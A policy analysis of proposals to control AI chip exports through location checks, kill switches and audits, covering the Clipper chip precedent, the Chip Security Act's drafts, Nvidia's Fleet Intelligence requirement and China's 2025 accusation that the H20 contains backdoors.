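Clipper also failed commercially. AT&T was the only company to build a full product around it, a telephone encryption device called the TSD-3600E. AT&T had planned to use an ordinary cipher without escrow, but the government persuaded it to switch and promised to buy a large number of the devices. A February 1993 government memo in the files of the privacy group EPIC (1993) put the order at 9,000 devices for about $9 million. According to *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, the government was the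 only major customer and left most of its devices unopened in storage for more than ten years. Clipper was defunct by 1996 (Crypto Museum, *Clipper Chip*).

It is hard to say how much of this was due to distrust. The device cost around $1,000, a lot for a telephone accessory, but the memo gave the same price with or without Clipper. Blaze thinks key escrow would have failed even if its technical and trust problems had been solvable. Encryption software was becoming almost free, while Clipper required people to buy hardware. By the end of the decade the government had relaxed the export rules, so companies could sell strong encryption to the mass market without a special license.

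### What carries over to AI chips

Blaze's finding suggests that hardware controls could be hard to enforce. The government relied on a check inside a device owned by the person it wanted to watch, who had plenty of time to look for a way around it. A smuggler with a rack of chips in Shenzhen is in the same position. Blaze found the flaw with a sample card and some simple experiments, even though much of the design was classified, which suggests that BIS should let outsiders attack a control before relying on it.

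Blaze also considered a repair in which the chips would limit the number of false fields they accepted, perhaps by destroying themselves after too many. But an attacker could then have disabled an honest user's device by injecting noise into the line. A geofence has the same weakness if it treats missing or late replies as proof of smuggling. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for adding governance features to AI hardware, suggests that chips could refuse to operate unless they can prove they are near a trusted landmark. An attacker might be able to disable such chips without any keys by slowing the network around their data center.

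Clipper's commercial failure is a weaker guide to how buyers would respond to controls on AI chips. Customers who disliked Clipper could use encryption software that cost almost nothing, but no software can replace an H100. Chinese chipmakers sell alternatives, though Transformer judged in 2025 that they were still far behind in quality and scale. Buyers may therefore accept controls on AI chips that they would have refused on a telephone, at least until a competitor catches up.

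The government also had other ways to get the evidence Clipper was meant to provide. Blaze cites an official report on 3,194 wiretaps in a single year. Investigators encountered encryption six times, and it never kept them from getting the evidence. They could usually find an unencrypted copy on a computer. BIS has no comparably easy substitute for a location check, because its officers inspect so few shipments.

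CAIS Action Fund, which supports location checks, rejects the comparison with Clipper on three grounds: a location check needs no new hardware, it cannot read data, and companies would run it openly, rather than the government running it in secret. The point about data is the most persuasive, because Clipper existed to expose private conversations, whereas a delay measurement reveals nothing about the work a chip is doing. The point about hardware is correct but less reassuring, because the check relies on a secret key that Nvidia already builds into the chip. Company control may not reassure a foreign buyer either, since Nvidia has to obey American law.

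### Trust and market share

Reber's claim about trust is a prediction about buyers, and it could come true even if the control were perfectly secure. A foreign ministry might accept that no hacker could trigger a kill switch and still refuse to buy chips that Washington can turn off. That buyer fears the authorized user, so better cryptography would not help. Customers who distrust the vendor might also disconnect monitoring software or delay updates, which can create ordinary security problems.

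The same prediction is also about Nvidia's own sales. Transformer reads the company's objections to backdoors and to tracking as a single worry, that overseas customers will lose trust and buy elsewhere. CAIS Action Fund argues that chip companies resist because they profit from every chip they sell, including those that end up in China. Nvidia published its post in Chinese, which suggests that it was thinking about customers in China. A commercial motive does not make the prediction wrong, and Nvidia probably knows its customers better than Congress does.

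Some people who don't sell chips share the concern. John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law at the University of California, Los Angeles, said in Marketplace's *Should the U.S. put location trackers on AI chips?* that many potential buyers would "rightly" be uncomfortable with the surveillance involved. He thought requiring trackers could backfire by giving people in China and elsewhere more reason to invest in their own technology. In the same report, Jacob Feldgoise, the CSET researcher, said that trackers could effectively deter smugglers. Both could be right, since smugglers and the buyers who would object to surveillance are mostly different people.

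CAIS Action Fund uses the same concern about trust to argue for location checks. It says that if the United States cannot tell where its chips go, it will restrict sales to whole regions where smuggling is common, and that those restrictions also push countries toward Chinese suppliers and make America look unreliable. Buyers would therefore accept a location check in exchange for wider access. That seems plausible for a buyer who would otherwise get no chips, but less convincing for one who can already buy them freely and would gain only a new obligation. Neither Nvidia nor its critics estimate how many customers a check would drive away, so this is the least tested part of the dispute.

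### Does the argument reach location checks?

The post does not discuss location verification directly. It mentions tracking only in the phone comparison, where Reber objects to using optional software as a model for a hardware kill switch. His first three premises apply mainly to controls that can stop a chip. A plain location check cannot stop a chip, and it can run in software that the owner can inspect and remove.

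CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia's statement that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors" and argues that a location check is such a feature. It also points out that Nvidia encourages customers to monitor power use and temperature, which could reveal when a company is training a model. A chip's rough location is much less sensitive than that data.

But Reber's distinction combines two questions: whether a control is in software or hardware, and whether the user can refuse it. The monitoring service Nvidia announced in December 2025 was reassuring on both counts, because customers would choose whether to install the software, its code would be open to inspection, and it could read data from a GPU but not change the GPU's settings. If the law required customers to run the same program, the code would be just as safe, but they could no longer refuse it. The telemetry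 comparison has the same limitation, because a customer who shares temperature readings to keep machines healthy has not agreed to report to an export regulator.

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that cloud providers outside the United States whose main business is renting out AI chips would have to use Fleet Intelligence to verify location (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Three days later, chief executive Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that the tool was a way to detect and prevent smuggling (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). Nvidia therefore no longer treats the customer's choice as essential for location software, though this does not contradict what Reber wrote about kill switches.

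Even for kill switches, Reber's conclusion that nobody should ever build one goes further than his premises support. He shows that a built-in shutdown would be dangerous and hard to correct, and that some buyers would resent it. He would also have to show that these drawbacks always outweigh the benefit of stopping misuse, but he does not estimate that benefit and says only that governments have "many tools" for protecting their countries. His case is persuasive against a universal shutdown key, which would put every chip at risk to disable the minority that are stolen, but his main remaining argument against a location check that leaves the chip running is the one about trust.

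## Location checks by law and by contract

A data center may run location software because the operator wants it, the vendor insists on it, or the law requires it. The code can be identical in each case, but the operator's freedom to refuse it differs greatly.

If location-check software is optional, a company in Kuala Lumpur that rents out 10,000 Nvidia GPUs, for example, could remove it and go on buying chips. If Nvidia requires the software by contract, the company can still remove it, but Nvidia may then refuse to sell it more chips. Nvidia can also make an exception for a customer it trusts or fears losing. A legal requirement removes that discretion, because an exporter who ships chips without the check breaks the law no matter who the customer is.

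A law would also bind every American chipmaker, so a buyer could not avoid the check by switching from Nvidia to another one. But the text of a law is public and limits what officials can demand, and courts can interpret it. Nvidia can change its contract terms with the next order and does not have to publish them. A buyer who fears hidden controls may therefore be better off under the law than under the contract.

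Congress began in May 2025 by seeking location verification for every restricted AI chip, but now seems ready to accept inspections instead. Nvidia has moved in the opposite direction over the same period. Its monitoring software was optional at first, and the company now plans to require some customers to use it.

### The Chip Security Act as introduced

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) on May 8, 2025. The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on every restricted AI chip before export. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical method, so the bill would not require new circuits. License holders would also have to tell BIS promptly if they obtained "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place or with the wrong user, or that someone had tampered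 with it.

A second stage required Commerce to study additional mechanisms with the Defense Department within a year. These included "workload verification", which means checking what a chip is computing, and ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. If Commerce found any of these mechanisms appropriate, it had to make them mandatory within another two years.

The bill required only location checks, not a kill switch. But disabling a stolen chip is an obvious way to modify its functionality, and Commerce could have ordered it without going back to Congress. Nvidia therefore had good reason to take the possibility seriously in 2025.

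The opening section of Cotton's bill also suggests that chip security could allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger shipments to more countries. Commerce would have to report any changes it recommended, but the bill would not require it to relax any restrictions, even if buyers met their new obligations.

### How the text changed

The sponsors were soon working on a milder version. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a replacement text dated July 15, extended the first deadline from 180 days to a year. It required sellers to have chips "secured by" a mechanism instead of "outfitted with" one, and it listed periodic on-site audits first among the acceptable mechanisms. It also added the clause on kill switches that CAIS Action Fund later quoted. The draft came three weeks before Reber published Nvidia's case against built-in controls.

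The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on March 26, 2026. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* reported a 42–0 vote, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) described a voice vote. Bloomberg Government also reported that the indictment of a Super Micro co-founder the week before had made the bill more urgent. Chairman Brian Mast said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that a country exporting advanced chips needs confidence that the Chinese military will not get them.

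Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by a supporter who wants faster action, quotes the main provisions of the committee's version. In June, Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan, the bill's sponsor in the House, offered a further version in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a proposed addition to the annual defense bill. The main differences are as follows:

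| | Introduced, May 2025 | Committee version, March 2026 | Huizenga's amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days | One year | One year, with a report to Congress after 210 days |
| What the mechanism must do | Verify the chip's location | Show whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a country of concern | The same, as far as Commerce's own recommendations support it |
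| Can on-site audits take the place of software? | Not clearly | Yes, if Commerce agrees | Yes, if Commerce agrees |
| What companies must report | Credible information about a move, a new user or tampering | Any failure to confirm that a chip is not in a country of concern | The same, but Commerce may leave this duty out |
| Stronger mechanisms later | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them | Commerce may require them |

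Under the reporting duty in Cotton's version, an exporter that never looked for its chips would have had little to report. The committee's version requires a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of the countries of concern, once the company has had a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. Companies would then have to tell BIS about a chip that stops responding, even if nobody knows where it went. This should catch more smuggling but also produce many false alarms from honest operators. Huizenga's amendment provides only that the final rule "may include" such a duty, so Commerce could drop it if the alarms looked unmanageable.

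The timetable is slow for such fast-changing technology. If the president signed the June text at the end of December 2026, Commerce would have to send Congress a report by late July 2027, publish a draft rule by late September, and issue a final rule by the end of the year. Rehman calculates that stronger mechanisms might not become mandatory until about four years after enactment. The post attributes the longer deadlines to industry pressure, but this is an assumption.

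The requirement would not cover most chips that are already abroad. It applies when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country, so a server that stays with its owner in Malaysia appears to need no new mechanism.

### Inspections in place of software

Both 2026 versions define a "chip security mechanism" broadly enough to include measures that require nothing in the chip itself. Huizenga's amendment lists periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site, written confirmation from a company that it can account for all its chips, location checks using a trusted server, and anything else that Commerce thinks can show "with significant confidence" that a chip has not been diverted. An operator could in principle comply by letting someone count its machines on site, without installing any software.

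But Commerce, not the operator, would make that choice. The amendment lets Commerce set different requirements for different regions and companies according to the risk of diversion. For example, it could accept audits in Germany and insist on location checks in Malaysia. A host state that objects to the software would then have to persuade Commerce that its data centers are low-risk.

Written confirmation is the easiest option, and the amendment mainly reserves it for companies headquartered in the United States and their subsidiaries. The bill calls this an "attestation", meaning a statement by the company rather than a cryptographic report produced by a chip. The company must keep continuous and secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. An American cloud company with a data center in Johor could probably meet this standard, but a Malaysian company next door would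 probably have to accept audits or software, even if it had bought the same chips.

The bill would also require Commerce to explain how its rules apply in host states with data privacy laws or data localization laws, which require companies to keep certain data inside the country. Commerce would have to be flexible where those laws call for a different approach. An inspector's report might be easier to reconcile with them than a stream of messages to a foreign server.

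Rehman objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, when inspectors should arrive at random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspectors do. An operator who knows the date can bring equipment in for the day. The replica servers in the Super Micro case suggest a worse problem, because an operator could keep convincing dummies in the racks all year. To detect them, an audit would need to authenticate each chip, which is most of what a location check requires.

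Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, has said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". The bill's text is much weaker, since it would let Commerce require either something close to tagging or far less.

### Does the bill ask for a shutdown power?

Huizenga's amendment keeps the clause saying that the bill should not be read as requiring kill switches or geofencing. The same clause is in the July 2025 draft, so the committee's version almost certainly had it too. The amendment leaves out workload verification and ways to modify the functionality of stolen chips, two subjects that Cotton wanted Commerce to study.

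The clause is still weaker than a ban. It says that the law does not *direct* Commerce to require a kill switch, while the provision on stronger mechanisms sets out what Commerce *may* require. For that purpose, Commerce must examine, among other things, any method it considers appropriate for preventing "unauthorized use". A determined official could argue that a shutdown feature is such a method, and that under the clause Commerce doesn't have to require one but still can. A court might well reject this argument, since the clause's intent is fairly plain. Congress could settle the point by writing that Commerce "may not" require a kill switch.

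Another line in the same list preserves BIS's existing enforcement powers under the Export Control Reform Act. BIS attaches conditions to licenses under that act, and the new bill would not clearly stop it from trying to add a shutdown condition.

The clause gives firmer protection against changes to the chip itself, because Commerce could not use this law to order a location check that needs "physical changes to hardware". That answers Reber's complaint about permanent flaws, since a vendor can repair or withdraw software and firmware. But the protection for cybersecurity has become weaker. The July 2025 draft ruled out directing Commerce to require anything that would "undermine" a chip's cybersecurity, while the 2026 amendment rules out only what would "meaningfully undermine" it. Almost any new software adds some risk, so the original wording might have blocked the location check too.

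### The industry's objections

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* extends Reber's security argument to location checks. It argues that a bill meant to keep chips out of China could make those chips less secure, and that the harm could spread to allied countries that rely on them. The warning is fair for badly written software with deep access to a server, but it applies less to a check that can only read from a chip, and not at all to an audit.

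In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, a chipmakers' trade group whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill on different grounds. It called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

The claim of infeasibility was stronger against the original bill, which gave the whole industry 180 days to equip its chips. Even that version limited Commerce to techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the day of enactment, and later versions keep that limit. If location checks proved impractical for some products, Commerce could accept audits instead. The association may have feared that officials would be too optimistic about what is feasible. That fear is reasonable, but it concerns how Commerce would apply the law.

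A later account from Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, makes the objection look even weaker. Foster told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could implement the bill's measures, according to a summary by Newsroom America. He described their reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the account.

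Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account alone would not settle the matter, but it fits what Nvidia was already doing. Almost a year earlier, the company had announced software that could estimate a GPU's location, so it is hard to see how it could have believed that location checks were impossible. The trade group could still have been right about other members, whose chips may lack the same attestation features. Foster's account mainly undermines the idea that Nvidia itself resisted for engineering reasons. The company may still have resisted because of cost, customers' trust or lost sales, none of which depends on whether the check works.

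### The defense bill

The sponsors chose to attach the Chip Security Act to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense policy bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century, so a measure that gets into the final text is very likely to become law. Huizenga had drafted an amendment to do this in August 2025. The version published by the House Rules Committee (2025) required a mechanism that "permits location verification".

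The 2026 attempt has gone much further. In July, the Senate's managers planned to include the bill in the NDAA along with two others, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report republished by the Office of Senator Banks. The other two are the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, and the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales of the machines that make chips. In August, three conservative groups, including Heritage Action, urged House leaders to keep all three bills in the final package, according to *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (Chalfant, 2026).

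Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, did not signal support for the bills until December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quotes Politico. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported the next day that Scott's was the last approval needed, and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures. The final text was not yet public. Faisal describes the Chip Security Act as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that negotiators kept the choice between software and inspections.

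The final wording could still matter a great deal to Nvidia. Huizenga's amendment tells Commerce to assess every year how competitive foreign AI chips are, and lets it waive the requirements if they place an undue burden on American companies. To grant a waiver, Commerce must also find that the requirements are inconsistent with national security and that its other export powers have not dealt with the foreign competition. It must then give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. A waiver would therefore require Commerce to produce figures on whether security checks drive buyers away, which neither Nvidia nor its critics have done.

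### Fleet Intelligence, from option to condition

Nvidia announced optional monitoring software for its customers in December 2025, without waiting for the law. In May 2026 it was still offering the software as a convenience, by then under the name Fleet Intelligence. The software is free, and Martin reports that Nvidia described it as a managed service with open-source code that could give a customer an overview of its GPUs worldwide, monitor their health and verify their integrity cryptographically.

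The software collects machine readings such as temperature and power use, along with the evidence Nvidia needs to confirm each chip's identity and firmware. It estimates location from how long messages take to reach Nvidia's servers. The customer can see the results, and presumably Nvidia can too, because it runs the service. Because the code is open, a customer's engineers can check what data the software sends out, but they can't use the code to check what Nvidia does with the data afterwards.

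On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence at neoclouds, newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, outside the United States. It now also described the software as a secure tool for verifying the location and identity of products "for U.S. export compliance". Faisal writes that the software can track processors for US government audits. Data that customers once collected to keep their machines running may therefore become evidence of whether they have broken US law.

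The new rule will have to expand the service considerably to catch much smuggling. Nvidia told Martin that Fleet Intelligence monitors more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company at the center of the smuggling inquiry, reportedly imported 136,000.

The policy also covers fewer buyers than the bill does. As announced, it applies to foreign neoclouds, which leaves out American cloud companies' data centers abroad, as well as universities, banks and ministries that run their own machines. A front company that buys servers only to send them to China might not count as a neocloud. Nvidia also sells many of its chips inside servers that other companies build, so it would need those companies to pass the condition on to their buyers.

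For the companies it covers, Nvidia's contract is stricter than the law would be. Under the Chip Security Act, a neocloud in Singapore might satisfy Commerce by letting auditors inspect its site. Nvidia's policy requires it to run the software, and Nvidia says it will also keep inspecting customers' sites. The bill's limits do not protect the customer from these requirements, because the clause on kill switches restricts Commerce but not Nvidia.

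Nvidia has not given a start date for the requirement. Neither the announcement, as Martin reports it, nor Huang's written testimony three days later specifies whether the requirement covers chips that customers already own, how quickly a customer must explain a missing GPU, or when Nvidia would pass a result to BIS. Huang did tell the senators that Nvidia was "firmly committed to sharing information" with the government. A cautious buyer should assume that BIS can get the location data.

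The pending law would make that assumption even safer. Cotton's original bill would let Commerce keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it, and require license holders to provide the necessary information. Huizenga's amendment would extend that requirement to anyone involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale or physical security. If it passes, Commerce could ask Nvidia for the data Fleet Intelligence has collected, regardless of what Nvidia had promised its customers.

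The most important gap is what happens to customers who refuse location checks. Nvidia could decline to sell them more chips, end their technical support or withhold firmware updates, and these penalties differ greatly in severity.

At least one business partner has accepted the idea. Richard Rudometkin is a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a regional base in Malaysia. He told Martin that if promising to use Fleet Intelligence helped customers get approval for GPUs, "by all means, we're going to do it". He objected instead to BIS's new licensing rule, which he feared could end up "vilifying an entire region". His answer supports the view that buyers will accept location checks to get chips, though a dealer gives up much less than the company whose machines report to Nvidia.

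### What changed in a year

Pressure from Washington explains the new policy much better than technical progress does. The technology changed very little between December 2025 and November 2026. Nvidia already had software that could estimate a GPU's location, and it already knew that smuggling was a political problem.

Much of that pressure came from the Megaspeed case. Nvidia's checks had failed to account for some 50,000 of Megaspeed's GPUs, and federal investigators are looking into whether the company smuggled GPUs into China. The inquiry reached Nvidia's leadership in November 2026, when news outlets reported that Jensen Huang had an undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials believe to be a Chinese spy. According to Martin, Nvidia's board reportedly forced Huang to resign as chief executive and reinstated him 11 days later. Nvidia announced the location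 checks within about a week.

Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) linked the allegations to the three chip bills as early as November 10. Nash's *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (2026) reported that Huang's return had itself prompted calls from both parties for tighter limits, and that the Commerce Department had restricted seven Asian firms. By the end of the month, Nvidia could no longer expect Congress to leave the matter to the company.

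A location check would also be most useful for a customer like Megaspeed, a large foreign neocloud that bought openly and had real data centers. If every one of its GPUs had been required to respond to Nvidia's servers, tens of thousands of missing responses would have been hard to overlook. Nvidia would still have had to determine whether those chips were in China, in a warehouse or switched off, and decide whether to stop selling to a valuable customer while it found out.

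BIS's remote-access rule added a legal reason for exporters to know more about their customers, because whether they need a license can depend on what they know about a data center's Chinese clients. Nvidia said it would apply the rule worldwide and asked Congress to give the rule a basis in statute. Fleet Intelligence can help show that the machines are where the buyer said they would be, but it does not identify whose work they are running, so Nvidia still needs its customers to screen their own clients.

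A vendor that never checks on its chips can say, perhaps truthfully, that it didn't know they had moved. Collecting location data makes that harder to claim, for example if the vendor's servers show that 5,000 GPUs stopped reporting in one week. This risk may have made Nvidia reluctant to collect such data in the past, but ignorance had become a poor defense once prosecutors and senators were asking what it knew about Megaspeed.

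Nvidia may also have gained an advantage by moving first. The bill requires Commerce to use techniques that are feasible on the day it becomes law, and Fleet Intelligence will be an obvious example. If Commerce adopts Nvidia's system as a model, Nvidia won't have to build one designed by someone else. CSET's recommendation that an independent body run the servers might then be harder to carry out, because Nvidia's own system would already be in place.

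### Huang before the Senate

The Banking Committee questioned Huang on December 3. Scott asked in his opening statement whether companies could hold America's most sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight", according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Warren accused Huang of repeatedly lying to justify selling chips to China.

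In his written statement, Huang defended Nvidia's past conduct but admitted that until recently he had not seen the company's place in geopolitics clearly enough. He wrote that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them to China, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so. He also said he had never given the former executive confidential information. These claims are about what he and the company believed, and they could be true even if Nvidia had failed to notice large-scale smuggling. Faisal reported that Huang acknowledged during the hearing that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia's chips into China.

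Huang offered Fleet Intelligence as part of the answer to smuggling, but added that no company could stop it alone. He also announced a chief compliance officer, a vice president of global intelligence and a board committee on export controls. The chief security officer will now report directly to Huang. Reber held that post when he wrote against built-in controls.

Senator Jim Banks, who sponsors the AI Overwatch Act, was unimpressed by Nvidia's change of tone. He said that the company had spent $5 million lobbying against his earlier bill and was now claiming to be for it. Nvidia's record gives some reason to wonder whether it would keep a voluntary policy after the inquiry ends. The company can drop a contract term once the pressure that led to it eases, which is probably the best argument for putting the requirement into law.

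### Does the new policy contradict the old refusal?

Nvidia's new policy is consistent with what Reber's post said about kill switches and backdoors. Nvidia announced the requirement openly, customers can read the software's code, and, according to Nvidia's 2025 description, the software cannot change a GPU's settings.

But Nvidia's reassurance in 2025 rested on user control as well as the absence of a kill switch. Reber defended monitoring software because the user controlled it, and Nvidia launched its own service on the same terms. A neocloud that must run Fleet Intelligence to keep buying chips has lost much of that control. Nvidia has given up the principle that location software should be the customer's choice, at least for one class of customers, before any law required it to.

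Whether Nvidia has given up more depends on the penalty for customers who refuse location checks. Nvidia may decline a customer's next order, as any seller may, and the customer's existing chips would be unaffected. If it withheld security updates from machines the customer already owns, it would be using its control of the firmware to punish the customer remotely. That would fall short of a kill switch, but Nvidia could no longer claim that its customers control their own hardware.

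## China's suspicion of the H20

Nvidia designed the H20, a data-center chip, for Chinese customers. It launched the chip in 2023, after the United States banned it from selling more advanced models to China, according to Yicai Global's *Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns*. The H20 is a slimmed-down H100. Nvidia cut its arithmetic speed to stay within the US limits but kept a large, fast memory, so the chip is still useful for inference (running a trained model).

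The Trump administration blocked H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), a newsletter article on Chinese technology policy, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the chip was no longer advanced and that selling it could slow the growth of Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival. Their remarks made many people in China more skeptical of the H20, and China's Commerce Ministry denied having asked for it. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that a group of Democratic senators objected that such chips gave China capabilities that its own chips could not. Nvidia expected to sell hundreds of thousands more H20s.

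### The summons of July 31

On July 21, China's Ministry of State Security warned on its WeChat account that foreign chips, devices and software might contain deliberate backdoors, which manufacturers could trigger with special signals. It suggested that people in sensitive posts use Chinese chips and operating systems. Ten days later the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia.

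The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) told Nvidia to explain the "backdoor security risks" of the H20 and submit supporting documents, according to a translation in Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible 'Security Risks' of Exported H20 Chips* (2025). The CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. As grounds, it said that US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was "mature".

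Nvidia replied the same day that its chips had no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them". On August 5, it published a longer blog post against kill switches.

News outlets disagreed about how much the CAC had alleged. Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025) reported that the regulator had asserted a backdoor vulnerability in the H20, caused by tracking and shutdown technology built into the chip. In Geopolitechs' translation, the CAC's notice treated it as known that Nvidia's chips had "serious security issues", but did not state that the H20 contained tracking or shutdown technology. *Nvidia summoned by China's cyberspace watchdog over security risks* (2025), an English report by the state broadcaster CGTN, said only that the chips "have been alleged" to pose serious risks.

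All three laws let officials summon a company when they find significant security risks, but a summons is not a penalty under Chinese law. Geopolitechs thought Nvidia might face fines of up to 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. A formal cybersecurity review was a greater threat to the company. The CAC opened one on the American memory-chip maker Micron on March 31, 2023, and failed the company on May 21. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products, and many other Chinese companies became wary of buying them.

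### From an American proposal to a Chinese accusation

The CAC did not spell out how its two grounds led to the H20. The reasoning seems to be:

1. American politicians want exported AI chips to have tracking features.
2. Nvidia already has the technology to track its chips and shut them down.
3. The H20 may therefore contain that technology.
4. Someone in the United States could use it against the chip's Chinese owner.

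The first step is correct. Senator Cotton had introduced the Chip Security Act in May, and the White House's AI Action Plan, published the week before the summons, recommended that officials explore "new and existing location verification features" on advanced chips. The CAC must have noticed the word "existing," which suggests that some chips already have such features.

The second step is about half right. CGTN's report paired the CAC's claim about unnamed experts with a remark by Representative Bill Foster that the technology for tracking chips was readily available and that much of it was already in Nvidia's products. Foster was right in that a chip that can sign a message with its own key has most of what a delay-based location check needs. But his remark, as CGTN reported it, was about tracking, and the public evidence for remote shutdown was weaker in 2025. Researchers thought a vendor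 could probably add an expiring license through a firmware update, but that doesn't show that Nvidia had built one.

The third step has the least support. If chips already reported their location to Washington, Congress would have had little reason to spend months on a bill requiring it. Nvidia also had a strong commercial reason to keep hidden controls out of a product made for China, since their discovery could have ended its business there. Neither point is conclusive, because an intelligence agency could have arranged something that Congress and most of Nvidia's staff knew nothing about. But that possibility applies equally to any foreign chip, and the CAC's two grounds don't make it more likely for the H20.

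The fourth step depends on what the hidden feature does. The United States would have learned very little from tracking a lawfully sold H20, since the chip was supposed to be in China. A shutdown command could do serious damage, but it would have to reach the chip, and a Chinese operator can keep its machines off the public internet.

A better argument for the CAC's position is that, even without a backdoor, a future US government could order Nvidia to send Chinese customers an update that disables their chips, because Nvidia controls the firmware and has to obey American law. *For Nvidia* (Chen, 2025), an essay adapted from advice to clients of the consultancy The Asia Group, reported that sources close to the CAC described the summons in roughly these terms, citing concern about future risks, specifically warnings that the United States could one day threaten China's security by disabling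 Nvidia chips remotely.

Nvidia's denial does not answer this argument, because the company said what its chips contained in July 2025 and could not promise what a court or a president might later order. Inspecting the H20 would not settle the argument either. The argument is also much broader than the accusation, since it applies to every Nvidia chip that takes updates and to much other American equipment.

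### Proving that a chip has no backdoor

*"Sophisticated" backdoors*, an article from the German technology outlet Heise, summed up the CAC's demand as a requirement that Nvidia prove it does not use backdoors. No vendor can fully meet that demand, because proving that a chip has no backdoor would require accounting for everything the chip could ever do.

A hidden circuit would be hard to find partly because the chip is so large. One security block of Petrie's proposed off-switch would use only about one two-millionth of an H100's transistors. A designer could also scatter the parts of such a small circuit among circuits with legitimate functions.

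There are three obvious ways to look for one:

| Method | What it could show | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Source review: Nvidia lets inspectors read its firmware and perhaps its circuit designs | Shutdown code, careless mistakes, commands missing from the manual | Anything in the finished chip that differs from the files Nvidia supplied |
| Independent testing: a laboratory runs the chip and records its behavior and network traffic | Unexpected messages, known vulnerabilities, whether the chip works without a connection | A function that stays dormant until it receives a secret signal |
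| Teardown: engineers strip a chip layer by layer and photograph the circuits | Large unexplained structures, or differences from the design files | Small changes among billions of transistors, tampering that leaves the visible wiring alone, and differences in other chips |

Testing would almost certainly miss a hidden function that responded only to one particular 128-bit number. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ such numbers, so a laboratory that tried a billion every second would need around 10²² years to try them all.

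Combining the methods would make a backdoor harder to hide. Inspectors could compile the firmware themselves and check that the result matches what the chip is running, then compare a teardown with the circuit designs. But a teardown destroys the chip, so inspectors could not examine the chips in use as thoroughly. They would also need Nvidia's most valuable trade secrets, which Nvidia would have good reason not to give to a government that supports its competitors.

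The CAC could have asked for something narrower. Running H20s in a laboratory for six months without any outside connection would show that they do not need a monthly license from abroad, though it could not rule out a timer set for the seventh month. Operators can record all traffic leaving the servers and hold back updates until someone has examined them. In July, the Ministry of State Security similarly recommended planning how to apply patches, checking device logs and watching for abnormal traffic. These precautions reduce the danger whether or not a backdoor exists, and they do not require trusting Nvidia.

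The accusation may be true, but China has not published technical evidence for it. The CAC's notice did not identify a vulnerability, cite a test result or name an expert, and China provided no such evidence with the restrictions that followed. A security agency might keep a real discovery secret to protect its methods or exploit the flaw. However, proof of an American kill switch would have badly damaged Nvidia's reputation with governments around the world, so Beijing would have had a strong incentive to publish it.

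### What Beijing did next

Chen's expectation that H20 sales would stay strong after the summons soon looked too optimistic. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported on August 12 that the authorities had sent notices to a range of companies over the previous few weeks discouraging use of the chip. The authorities objected most strongly to its use in government or national security work, whether by state enterprises or private firms.

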